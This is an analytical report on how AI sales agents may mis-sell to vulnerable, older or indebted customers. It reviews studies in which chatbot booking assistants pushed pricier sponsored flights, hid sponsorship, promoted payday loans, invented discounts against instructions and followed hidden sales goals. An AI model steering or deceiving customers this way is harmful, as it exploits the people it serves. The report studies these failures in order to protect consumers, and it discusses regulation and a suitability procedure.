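*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used scripted customers to test 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model chose between recommending a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

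In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with a non-sponsoring airline. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and many did so in most trials. When they did, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21%. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights.

The figure for hidden sponsorship is rough because a language model judged the replies. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. Its results on flight recommendations broadly agree with the original ones, but on one set of 1,000 replies, one judge found hidden sponsorship in 33% and another in 5%.

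### Customers who were poor or in debt

Wu and colleagues included clues to the customer's wealth, such as an occupation, in the request. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64.1% of the time to richer customers and 48.6% of the time to poorer ones. Maier and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all ten of their open models. But when a customer had asked for a different airline, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next, reasoning before they replied, mentioned the sponsored flight more often to poorer customers.

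Sparing poor customers high prices offers limited protection. A model that judges customers by wealth could classify the widow as able to afford the more expensive product because of her annuity.

The models also showed less restraint than one might hope when the customer had very little money. In one test, he could afford only the cheaper flight, but they still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average. When he could afford neither, they recommended it 32% of the time, although buying it would have put him further into debt. Wu and colleagues' explanation for the lower figure is that a customer is unlikely to buy a ticket he can't pay for. If they are right, the restraint served the company's interest, and an agent that could also arrange credit would have less reason to hold back.

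The worst results came from payday loans, which are short, very expensive loans made for people in financial trouble. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The user then described serious money problems and asked for advice. The models could easily have declined under this instruction, but nine of them recommended the loans in at least 60% of replies. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in 0% to 1%.

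Maier and colleagues found such promotion in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. They counted by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". This method would also count warnings against the loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such miscounts were rare.

A model that did well on one test did not always do well on another. Claude 4.5 Opus refused to push payday loans, but it hid the sponsorship at least 95% of the time when it brought up a sponsored flight. Someone approving a sales agent therefore needs test results for each kind of harm. Newer models have since replaced most of those in these tests, but most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested also followed a hidden sales goal.

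Telling models to put the customer first had mixed results. Most of the models tested by Wu and colleagues recommended the sponsored flight less often when given this instruction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. In the test by Maier and colleagues, the instruction cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues had more success by adding a sentence to the customer's message. It asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, and the open models still recommended sponsored flights 20% of the time.

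The request works "only if the user knows to write it", as Maier and colleagues put it, so the customers who would use this defence are largely the ones who need it least. A confused customer probably wouldn't know to make the request. She would have to suspect that the agent was steering her, remember what to ask for, and follow the comparison, which is hard on the phone even for someone with a good memory. She may also trust the agent enough that checking it seems rude.

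A deployer could have its agent compare the options for every customer without being asked. These experiments didn't test that, and their comparisons were easy because the flights differed mainly in price, so a rule to pick the cheapest was enough. Two annuities differ in interest rate, surrender charges and how soon the owner can withdraw her money. The widow's comparison would also have to include keeping her current annuity, and an agent rewarded only for sales has no incentive to list that option.

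Maier and colleagues did not test the table on payday loans. They argue that it wouldn't help there, since people in financial distress can't shop around.

### The buyers nobody tested

The experiments with people left out many of the vulnerable people this report is about. Salvi and colleagues excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a test of engagement. Sabour and colleagues turned away people with physical or mental illnesses, to protect them from distress. These rules are sensible, but many vulnerable customers are unwell or lose track of conversations, so the rules remove people like them.

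Older people were also scarce, with only 129 of the 2,012 book buyers aged 65 or over, or about 26 for each version of the shop. All of them regularly read eBooks and took paid surveys online. The stakes were also much lower than in buying an annuity. The books cost $7.40 on average, participants didn't have to spend their own money, and a poor choice would have meant only a few evenings with a dull book.

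Computer-science preprints seem to include no experiment that tests an AI seller on older or cognitively impaired buyers, though a medical journal may have published one. Existing results don't show whether such buyers are easier to persuade. If an AI persuades by supplying many facts, someone who can't take them in might be less affected by the arguments and more affected by pressure or a friendly manner.

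The nearest study is about moral judgement. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 younger adults two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves five. After each participant answered, ChatGPT argued for the opposite view. About a third of participants switched sides in each version. In the version where the sacrifice meant pushing a man off a bridge, older people with lower scores on a cognitive test were more likely to switch to ChatGPT's view.

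This is a reason for concern about customers with failing memories, but a weak one. Tamura and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance and describe their tests as exploratory. The link with cognitive ability appeared in only one of the two dilemmas. No participant reported a history of dementia, and nobody was asked to buy anything.

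## What research on ageing and elder abuse says about who is at risk

There are no experiments on older or impaired buyers, so the best available guide is research on how people lose money to other people. Most of it concerns fraud, in which a stranger deceives the victim about what she will get for her money, and financial abuse, in which someone she trusts, such as a relative or a paid carer, takes or misuses it. A mis-sale by a licensed firm may be neither, because the company is real and the salesperson may have told no lies. The rates of these crimes therefore can't be used as rates of mis-selling, but the studies help show who has trouble protecting their money.

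### How often strangers defraud older people

In *Prevalence of financial fraud and scams among older adults*, Burnes, Henderson and colleagues (2017) pooled 12 American studies covering 41,711 people and estimated that strangers defraud about 5.4% of older adults each year, with a margin of error from 3.2% to 7.6%. Studies that described particular scams one by one found a rate of 7.1%, while those that asked a single general question found 3.6%. Some people apparently don't think of a loss as fraud until they hear the scam described. The estimate applies to people who live at home with their mental abilities intact, so it leaves out many of those most at risk.

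*Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (National Institute of Justice, 2024) reports a much lower figure, from a national survey of about 51,200 adults. In 2017, 1.33% of people aged 60 or over had lost money to fraud in the past year and not got it back. The rate for younger adults was 1.21%, which is not significantly different. About two-thirds of the older victims had lost money on fraudulent products and services, such as technical support, car repairs and weight-loss products.

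Fraud against older people may be growing. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running national survey of older Americans. In 2008, 5.0% of those who answered said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years, and by 2022 the figure was 10.2%. The survey didn't define fraud, so some people may have counted attempts that failed.

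Abuse by relatives is at least as serious a problem. *Examining Health and Wealth Correlates of Perceived Financial Vulnerability* (Lichtenberg, Paulson and Han, 2020) cites a survey in which 5.2% of older adults had experienced financial exploitation in the past year. Family members had misappropriated the money in 60% of those cases.

### What the official loss figures count

Official loss figures are based on complaints. In 2025, Americans aged 60 or over reported losses of $7.7 billion to the FBI's internet crime centre, nearly 60% more than the year before, according to the Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026). The average loss was $38,000 per victim, according to *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), presented to the same committee in July on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America.

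In the 2017 survey, by contrast, older victims lost an average of $1,270, and the median loss was $200. Some of the gap arises because the figures are eight years apart and cover different kinds of fraud, but it is also partly because people who lose more are more likely to report it. Only 13% of older victims who lost $1,270 or less told the police, compared with 47% of those who lost more. Complaint figures therefore describe the worst cases better than the typical one.

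Estimates of the true total vary widely. Winters puts it at 7 to 25 times the reported losses, and the federation estimates more than $54 billion for people over 60 in 2025. For 2024, older adults reported losses of $2.4 billion to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, which thought the true figure might be as high as $81.5 billion. Any estimate that multiplies all reported losses by one factor will be too high, because victims are more likely to report large losses than small ones.

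Many victims don't complain because they don't know anything is wrong. By the end of 2025, the FBI had contacted more than 8,100 people who were in the middle of cryptocurrency scams, and 77% of them didn't know they were being scammed. The buyer of an unsuitable annuity has even less reason to suspect a problem, since the contract and the insurer are both genuine. So a deployer can't conclude from a low number of complaints that its sales agent is treating customers well.

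### A staged scam

Yu, Mottola and colleagues staged a scam for *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023) to avoid the problem of self-reporting. Posing as an invented government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", they contacted 644 older people in the Chicago area, whose average age was almost 86. They warned them by letter, email and phone of suspicious activity on their benefits files.

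Of the 203 people who answered the phone or rang in, 97 were sceptical and gave no information. The other 106 went along with the caller, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. Those 106 were 16% of everyone the researchers tried to reach, but about half of those who spoke to the caller. They include people who merely failed to question the story, so the figure overstates how many would have lost money.

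Only 15 of the 106 had dementia. As a group, the 106 knew less about finance and were less aware of scams than the sceptical people, but they were no lonelier and no more likely to report past fraud. A firm that protected only customers who had a dementia diagnosis or had been defrauded before would have missed most of them.

### How financial skill changes with age

The nearest evidence on lawful selling concerns credit. *The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009) examined ten financial choices, including mortgages, car loans and credit card fees. After allowing for differences in credit risk, it found that middle-aged borrowers paid the least in interest and fees, with the lowest payments at around age 53. Its leading explanation is that experience grows with age while analytical ability declines.

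Home equity loans, which let people borrow against the value of their homes, show how a lender can profit from a customer's mistake. Borrowers estimated what their home was worth, and then the lender valued it. The interest rate depended on which of three bands the ratio of the loan to the home's value fell into. If the borrower's estimate was too high, the lender moved her to a more expensive band. If it was too low, the loan officer could charge the higher rate that her own estimate implied.

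A valuation mistake that put a borrower in the wrong band added about 1.25 percentage points to the interest rate. Borrowers aged 70 were 16 percentage points more likely to make this mistake than borrowers aged 50. Among borrowers who didn't make it, the interest rate hardly varied with age. The lender could charge the higher rate without lying, because it had the correct valuation but no obligation to offer the lower rate. A sales agent rewarded for revenue would have the same reason to leave a customer's mistake uncorrected.

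Borrowers aged 20 did even worse, and were 35 percentage points more likely than 50-year-olds to make the mistake. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the differences may reflect when they were born rather than their age. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is not conclusive.

### Missed payments before a diagnosis

Credit records suggest that dementia can affect people's finances years before a doctor identifies it. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021) studied 81,364 people who lived alone and were on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who would develop dementia had an overdue payment, compared with 7.3% of similar people who never received the diagnosis. Just after diagnosis, the figures were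 7.9% and 6.9%. They found no such early warning before arthritis, glaucoma or a hip fracture, so illness in general doesn't explain the pattern.

A larger study, *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), followed 2.4 million people and found stronger effects. It matched medical and credit records by Social Security number, which is more reliable than the method Nicholas and colleagues used. Among people living alone, the effects before diagnosis were two to three times as large. Problems began up to seven years before diagnosis and included credit cards close to their limit and, later, overdue mortgages. People in couples were partly protected.

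Even so, a missed payment is weak evidence about any one customer. In the larger study, people a year from diagnosis were 19.5% more likely than usual to have an overdue payment, so an overdue payment raises the odds of undiagnosed dementia by only about a fifth. In the invented example of 10,000 customers, the agent needed evidence that made vulnerability about four times as likely before pressure became worthwhile. About eight independent clues of this strength would be enough. A system that records dozens of details about each customer might have that many, and a deployer could use the same clues to protect people.

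### Trouble ending a call

Low scam awareness is a more direct warning sign for sellers. Patricia Boyle and her colleagues at Rush University in Chicago gave 935 older people without dementia a five-statement questionnaire on scam awareness and followed them for about six years, according to the university's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia*. People with low awareness had twice the risk of developing Alzheimer's dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a lesser loss of mental ability. One of the statements, which the Penn Memory Center reproduces, was about having difficulty ending a call, even from a telemarketer.

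A later study of 1,092 people, *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease* (Boyle, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimated that people highly susceptible to scams developed Alzheimer's dementia at an average age of 90.9, compared with 98.2 for people with low susceptibility. The link remained after the researchers accounted for general cognitive ability.

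2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* points out that, at the time of the first study, no one had checked whether the questionnaire identified people who actually fell for scams. The staged scam has since provided some evidence that it does. Its participants came from the same long-running Rush project, and those who went along with the caller had the lowest scam awareness.

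People can also become more susceptible to scams before they meet the definition of mild cognitive impairment. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, even people with no diagnosable impairment were more susceptible if their mental abilities had declined faster over about five and a half years.

A customer who has trouble hanging up gives a sales agent more chances to make a sale, and that trouble may be an early sign of dementia.

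### Customers who don't know they are impaired

About half of people in their 80s have dementia or a lesser cognitive impairment, according to Agarwal and colleagues. *Correlates of missed or late versus timely diagnosis of dementia* (Chen, Power and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that health services fail to detect dementia in more than half of the people who have it.

Milder impairment is even less likely to appear in medical records. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* reports that only 1.2% to 1.5% of Medicare patients had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment between 2015 and 2019. Agarwal and colleagues report impairment short of dementia in 16% of people in their 70s and 29% of people in their 80s. The two sources define impairment differently and cover different ages, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a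 large gap.

People are often poor judges of their own decline. Incesoy and Düzel (2025), in *Diminished awareness, rather than hyperawareness, is more indicative for the progression*, followed people with mild impairment or worries about their memory and found that those who underestimated their problems were more likely to get worse than those who overestimated them. Families don't always step in. Nicholas and colleagues cite research showing that in couples, 80% of the people who manage the money keep doing so after a decline consistent with dementia.

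If a sales agent asked the widow in the running case whether she had memory problems, she could honestly say no. Her customer record would contain no diagnosis, and she might sound confident. A deployer therefore can't limit its protections to people who say they are vulnerable. Basic protections, such as asking whether the customer may soon need the money, have to apply to everyone considering a product that could do serious harm.

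### Isolation, bereavement and dependence

The evidence that loneliness and bereavement raise the risk is weaker than one might expect. Lichtenberg and colleagues list limited social support and poor physical health among the risk factors for exploitation, and one survey they describe also linked exploitation to depression and difficulty with everyday tasks. But loneliness made no difference in the staged scam. *Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, which is based on the Health and Retirement Study, found few risk factors consistently linked to fraud.

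Widowed people made up 22% of older fraud victims in the 2017 survey but only 8% of victims of all ages. This doesn't show that bereavement increases the risk, since older people are more likely to be widowed.

Isolation may increase risk mainly because it leaves nobody to question a purchase. In long-running investment frauds, scammers often tell victims to keep the investment secret from their families, according to the Senate Aging Committee. A sales agent that discourages a customer from consulting her daughter removes the same safeguard.

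Dependence puts people at risk in a different way, because a person who relies on someone for care or company may be afraid to refuse them. This is one reason the law considers the relationship between the two people as well as what was said.

### The elements of undue influence

Under California's Welfare and Institutions Code, courts must consider four factors when deciding whether persuasion was undue influence. These factors fit the version of the running case in which the agent rings the widow every day for two weeks.

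| Factor | What the court considers | The widow's case |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's vulnerability | Illness, impaired thinking, distress, isolation or dependence, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | She has memory loss and repeats questions during the calls |
| The influencer's apparent authority | Status as a relative, carer, professional, expert or similar | The agent presents itself as an annuity specialist |
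| The tactics | Controlling information or contact with others, affection, intimidation, haste or secrecy | The agent rings daily and talks her out of consulting her daughter |
| The fairness of the result | The economic consequences, any departure from earlier intentions, and the value received | New surrender charges tie up money she may need for care |

Scholars use similar lists. The psychologist Susan Bernatz, for example, looks for a susceptible victim, a relationship of trust, an influencer who actively arranges the transaction, and a financial loss.

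The first factor should worry deployers because it covers what the influencer should have known. A firm that keeps transcripts of every call will struggle to argue that it couldn't have noticed a customer asking the same question five times.

Under the California law, an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. A court might well find none if the agent had made only a single, accurate call to the widow. That call would still end in a mis-sale, so merely avoiding undue influence is too low a standard for a deployer.

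### Whether age itself raises the risk

Some scholars doubt that older people are easier to defraud. Toomey (2023), in *The Age of Fraud*, surveyed 388 Americans aged 25 to 35 and 364 aged 65 or over about scams during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, such as offers of early access to a vaccine. In the younger group, 12% had clicked a link, paid money or disclosed personal information, compared with 4% of the older group. Among people scammers had approached, the figures were 19% and 7%. Younger people were also more likely to report consequences.

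Toomey recruited participants through websites that pay people for online tasks. Older people who use these sites are probably more comfortable online than most people their age, and few are likely to have serious memory loss. He acknowledges that the question needs nationally representative research. But the 2017 survey, which was representative, also found no significant difference between older and younger adults.

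Leguizamon and colleagues found a similar pattern. They followed 304 people, with an average age of 62, who had answered six questions about their financial awareness and psychological vulnerability. The answers predicted who would later report fraud, but age did not. About 12.5% of those in the most vulnerable third reported fraud, compared with 1.9% in the least vulnerable third. There were only 19 cases in all, and 87% of the high-risk group reported no fraud, so the questions are better at showing which factors matter than at predicting which individuals will report fraud.

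*Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* reports that older victims tend to lose more money than younger ones. They also have less time to earn it back. Surveys that depend on memory are least reliable for people whose memories are failing. Toomey is probably right that people over 65, as a group, don't fall for fraud more often than younger adults. Boyle's findings can also be right, because an average for everyone over 65 doesn't show the risk to the smaller group whose judgement is declining.

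Toomey suggests that the usual assumption may partly reflect ageist stereotypes. The assumption has already shaped the law. Since 2018, US brokers have been able to place a temporary hold on the account of a client over 65 if they reasonably suspect exploitation. They can do this for younger adults only if a mental or physical impairment prevents the client from protecting their own interests. The legal scholar Nina Kohn has argued that laws meant to protect older people can restrict their privacy and their freedom to make decisions.

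This objection applies to sales agents too. A deployer that put every customer over 75 through extra checks would treat many capable people as though they couldn't manage their own money. It might even decide that older customers were too much trouble and stop offering them good products. Checks that depend on how risky the product is, or on signs of confusion during the call, avoid much of this problem, though they still take up some of capable customers' time. A customer who understands a product should remain free to make a choice that her family considers foolish.

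### How far the findings apply to lawful selling

The findings on mental decline are the most applicable to AI sales, because they concern the buyer's abilities rather than the seller's honesty. Someone who loses track of her bills will probably have trouble comparing annuities' surrender charges, whether the seller is a person or an AI.

The usual advice about fraud is less useful when the seller is lawful. The Senate Aging Committee tells older people to be suspicious of requests for gift cards or cryptocurrency and to check that an adviser has a licence, but a lawful seller passes both tests. The committee's advice to pause and talk to someone trusted before paying still applies, since it helps with unsuitable products as well as fake ones.

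Research on abuse by relatives applies least to AI sales agents. Relatives and carers may have built up years of trust, and some control the victim's food, medicine or transport, which a sales agent can't do. An agent that called often and remembered personal details might gain some of that trust, but these studies don't show how much. They do show that a deployer can't assume every relative is on the customer's side, because the family member it calls when it suspects something is wrong may be the one taking her money.

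## Deciding what counts as a suitable sale

A deployer that wants its sales agent to avoid mis-sales has to write down what a suitable sale is, in enough detail that someone could check a sale against the definition. Financial regulators have already written much of such a definition for human sellers. Their rules cover only some products and have gaps, but they are the best starting point.

### Four rules for human sellers

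The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers, requires them in *2111. Suitability* to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommended investment suits the customer. Since June 2020, this rule has not applied to recommendations covered by a stricter rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC rule, *Regulation best interest* in the eCFR, forbids brokers to put their own interest ahead of the customer's when making recommendations. It protects individuals who invest for personal or family purposes, so Rule 2111 now matters mainly for other customers, such as businesses.

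State law governs most annuity sales. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, wrote model regulation 275 for states to copy. Nearly every state has adopted some version, according to the NAIC (2025). Missouri's is *Suitability in Annuity Transactions*. The NAIC raised the model from a suitability standard to a best-interest standard in 2020.

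The UK's Consumer Duty is much broader. The FCA's *About the Consumer Duty* summarises it as a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price, customers' understanding and customer support.

| | Rule 2111 | Regulation Best Interest | Model 275 (Missouri) | Consumer Duty |
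|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies when | A broker recommends a security or investment strategy | A broker recommends one to an individual investing for personal purposes | A seller recommends or sells an annuity | A firm sells or promotes financial products to retail customers |
| Facts to collect | Nine listed facts | The same nine | Fourteen listed facts | No fixed list, though other FCA rules set lists for some products |
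| In writing | The reason for leaving out any listed fact | Costs and conflicts of interest, and the firm's procedures | Each recommendation and the reason for it | Evidence of customers' outcomes, in proportion to the firm's size |
| Does not cover | General financial education | Products that are not securities | Mass offers with no personal recommendation | Risks the firm reasonably believed the customer understood and accepted |

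### When the duties begin

The main duties in the three American rules apply once a seller makes a recommendation. FINRA does not define "recommendation", and whether a broker has made one depends on the facts and circumstances. Missouri's rule defines a recommendation as advice to an individual customer that is meant to lead, or does lead, to a purchase in line with that advice. General education and product brochures don't count.

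A firm can train its salespeople to stay on one side of this line, but an AI sales agent composes each reply anew, so it may describe an annuity neutrally to one customer and tell the next that it would be perfect for her. A deployer cannot rely on avoiding the duties by instructing the agent never to recommend anything. Agents in the SalesLLM tests invented discounts despite explicit instructions to keep to the script, and FINRA does not let a seller disclaim its responsibilities under Rule 2111. An agent can also steer a customer without using the word "recommend", as the chatbots in the eBook experiment did when they described the other books without enthusiasm. It is safest to specify that any message favouring a named product for a particular customer counts as a recommendation.

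Missouri also exempts direct-response offers, such as mailings, if the seller makes no recommendation based on information collected from the customer. This could tempt a deployer to have its agent ask nothing and pitch the same annuity to everyone. The exemption probably wouldn't cover an agent that adapts its pitch as the customer talks, since that closely resembles individual advice.

The Consumer Duty applies even if the firm recommends nothing. According to the FCA's *PRIN 2A.1 Application and purpose*, it protects prospective customers as well as existing ones. But it doesn't require a firm to give advice. A firm that sells without advising may assume that the customer's objective is to buy, use and enjoy the product, unless it knows or should know otherwise. A sales agent could therefore fall under the Duty without having to do a full suitability check.

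Firms and their senior managers keep these duties when they use AI agents, as the FCA reminded them in November 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing. The FCA also warned that such products can blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity. The Consumer Duty remains unchanged after the Mills Review, but A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*).

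### What the seller must find out

Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest list the same nine facts about the customer: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, and risk tolerance. Missouri's list of fourteen largely overlaps with these and adds several that matter for annuities, including annual income, insurance needs, the intended use of the annuity, how much of the customer's wealth could be turned into cash, and the source of the money to buy it.

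A seller can't skip the awkward questions. Under Rule 2111, a broker may leave out a listed fact only if he documents a specific reason for thinking it irrelevant. In Missouri, a customer who refuses to answer must sign a form saying she understands the consequences, and the insurer must have procedures to spot suspicious refusals. If one agent's customers decline to discuss their savings far more often than another's, the first agent may be encouraging them to.

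None of the American lists covers the customer's memory or ability to follow an explanation. The widow in the running case could answer all fourteen of Missouri's questions without her memory loss appearing on the form. The British rules come closer. In *PRIN 2A.7 General*, the FCA expects firms to help frontline staff identify signs of vulnerability, to ask for information that would let staff respond to a vulnerable customer's needs, and to make it easy for customers to disclose those needs.

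### Three tests of a recommendation

Rule 2111 divides suitability into three tests, and Regulation Best Interest keeps all three in a stricter form.

- The product must suit at least some investors. To judge this, the seller must understand its risks and rewards, and a broker who recommends a product without understanding it breaks the rule even if it turns out well.
- It must suit this customer, given the facts collected. Under Regulation Best Interest it must be in her best interest, and the broker must not put its own interest first.
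- A series of deals must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks fine alone. Regulators look at measures such as how often the account turns over.

A sales agent that misstates a surrender charge could fail the first test, because it would be recommending a product whose costs it had got wrong. The third test requires a memory of earlier deals, including those arranged by other agents or salespeople, so an agent that starts each conversation with no history can't apply it.

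Rule 2111 also forbids brokers from recommending a purchase unless they reasonably believe the customer can afford it. The booking assistants that recommended flights to customers who couldn't pay for them would have violated this requirement if it had applied to flights.

When a customer exchanges one annuity for another, Missouri requires the seller to consider the whole transaction, including any surrender charge on the old contract, a new surrender period, lost benefits and higher fees. The seller must also consider whether the new annuity would substantially benefit the customer over its life compared with the old one, and whether the customer has made another exchange in the past 60 months.

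The duty usually ends with the sale. According to SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, the regulation does not require brokers to monitor accounts afterwards, but a broker that agrees to monitor an account must meet the standard when it recommends holding an investment. Missouri's rule does not require monitoring either. Under the Consumer Duty, however, a firm with an ongoing relationship must act to avoid foreseeable harm for as long as the customer has the product, according to the FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*.

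### The gap around the seller's reward

The American rules on sellers' pay are limited and were written with human sellers in mind. Regulation Best Interest requires a firm to reduce incentives that could lead "a natural person", meaning a human salesperson, to put the seller's interest first. An AI agent isn't a natural person, so a deployer could argue that this duty doesn't cover the agent's sales rewards. The firm would still have to disclose or eliminate the conflict of interest, and it could not put its own interest first in a recommendation.

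Firms must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses based on selling particular securities within a limited period. That clause doesn't mention natural persons. A deployer that doubled its agent's reward for selling one fund during March would come very close to what the clause forbids, though a lawyer could dispute whether a training score is a bonus.

Missouri's rule is even weaker on this point. Sellers must avoid or manage material conflicts of interest, but the definition excludes commission, so the $7,000 the deployer would earn from the widow doesn't count. The seller must disclose that it earns commission, but has to estimate the amount only if the widow or her representative asks. A deployer could follow all of these rules and still train its agent on commission alone.

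### Groceries, gadgets and subscriptions

No suitability rule covers ordinary goods and subscriptions. An agent may sell a third vacuum cleaner to someone who already has two, provided it doesn't use unfair or deceptive practices. Owens and Law note that existing law also requires companies to disclose paid endorsements. They argue that this isn't enough, and that AI agents should have to act in the shopper's interest, under the same fiduciary duties that lawyers and financial advisers owe their clients.

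Their analogy works well for an agent that a shopper has asked to find the cheapest flight. It works less well for a shop's own AI assistant, because a human shop assistant doesn't owe the customer a fiduciary duty either. The best-interest rules set a standard between a fiduciary duty and no duty at all. Missouri's rule, for example, bars annuity sellers from putting their own financial interest first but explicitly does not make them fiduciaries.

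A deployer that sells ordinary goods could still use the suitability checks that are easy to carry out. Before selling a subscription, its agent could find out whether the customer already has one, knows that it renews, and can afford it.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and bans certain uses of AI outright. The ban on exploiting vulnerability, in Article 5(1)(b), has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

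1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers vendors and deployers.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. Its objective or its effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is narrower than the FCA's idea of vulnerability. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not. An agent that exploited a lonely person might instead fall under Article 5(1)(a), which separately bans harmful manipulation and deception.

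The harm must also be significant for each person. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the person is. Suppose an agent sold an unwanted €60 subscription to 100,000 older people. The total would be €6 million, but each loss would probably be too small for the ban to apply. EU consumer law would still apply, because it forbids misleading and aggressive selling even when the harm to each person is small. A large, lasting loss from an old person's savings could be significant enough for the ban. The guidelines give the example of an AI system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive abilities to target them with unnecessary insurance.

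A sales reward could bring an agent under the ban even if nobody intended it to exploit anyone. The law refers to the system's effect as well as its objective, and the guidelines describe exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability. Their section on the related ban on manipulation says a system may learn deceptive techniques simply because these improve its performance. This fairly describes what happened to the chatbots trained on user approval.

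There are also arguments against applying the ban. The guidelines say that regulators should interpret it narrowly, and that a system doesn't automatically exploit poor people just because it unintentionally has worse effects on them. A deployer could claim that its agent just sells badly to people with poor memories. That claim would be hard to defend if the agent had learned to press harder when a customer repeated herself, because it would then be using the vulnerability to make the sale. The claim would be even harder to defend if the deployer had noticed the pattern and not corrected it. When a system is unintentionally biased against disadvantaged groups, the guidelines treat the company as exploiting people if it knows that serious harm is likely and doesn't correct the system.

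*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding. Each case depends on its own facts. The ban is also a poor specification for a sales agent, because an agent could repeatedly mis-sell annuities through carelessness without breaking it.

### A procedure for the agent

The rules can be combined into four steps for any product that could do serious harm. Some steps go beyond what the law requires.

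1. Collect the facts. For an annuity these are Missouri's fourteen, plus two that the American lists lack: whether the customer's health or care needs may change soon, and whether she can explain in her own words what she would be giving up. If a fact is missing, the agent may give general information but may not recommend anything.
2. Check the conditions that forbid a sale. The agent must not proceed if the customer can't afford the product, if it would lock up money she may need, or if her answers contradict each other. A recent replacement sends the case to a person.
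3. Compare the alternatives. These include a cheaper product, and always include doing nothing. Missouri requires a seller to consider only the types of product it is licensed to sell, so this step asks for more than the rule does.
4. Write down the reason before making the recommendation. It must cite the recorded facts, state what the customer gives up, and deal with any fact that counts against the sale.

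The agent should write down its reason for a sale before the customer agrees to it. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any sale, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did for its harmful advice, so a reason written afterwards is likely to be a defence of the sale. Someone should also be able to trace each fact in the reason to a line of the transcript or a document.

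### The widow's exchange, line by line

Suppose the new annuity pays 0.75 percentage points more interest a year than the old one. Its surrender charge is 8% in the first year and falls by one point each year, so that it ends after eight years. Ignoring compound interest, and assuming she takes out all the money at once, the exchange leaves her better off only if

$$d \times t > s(t)$$

where *d* is the extra interest per year, *t* is the number of years before she takes the money out, and *s(t)* is the surrender charge at that time. With these figures, she is worse off if she cashes in the annuity at any point in the first five years. If she needs it for care after 18 months, she will have earned about $1,125 in extra interest and will pay a charge of about $7,000. If she never touches it for eight years, she gains $6,000, which is less than the $7,000 commission the deployer earns at the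 start.

| Item | What the agent should find | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, tax status | She is 79; the other two must be on file | Software |
| Need for cash | She may soon need the money for care | Software can compare the dates; a person must judge whether her answer is reliable |
| Existing products | She has an annuity she can cash in free of charge | Software |
| Earlier exchanges | Any in the past 60 months | Software, if it has records from other firms |
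| Cost of the exchange | A loss if she cashes in within five years | Software |
| Substantial benefit | At most $6,000 by the age of 87, if she never needs the money | A person |
| Her understanding | She can't say what the new charges are | A person, from her own words |
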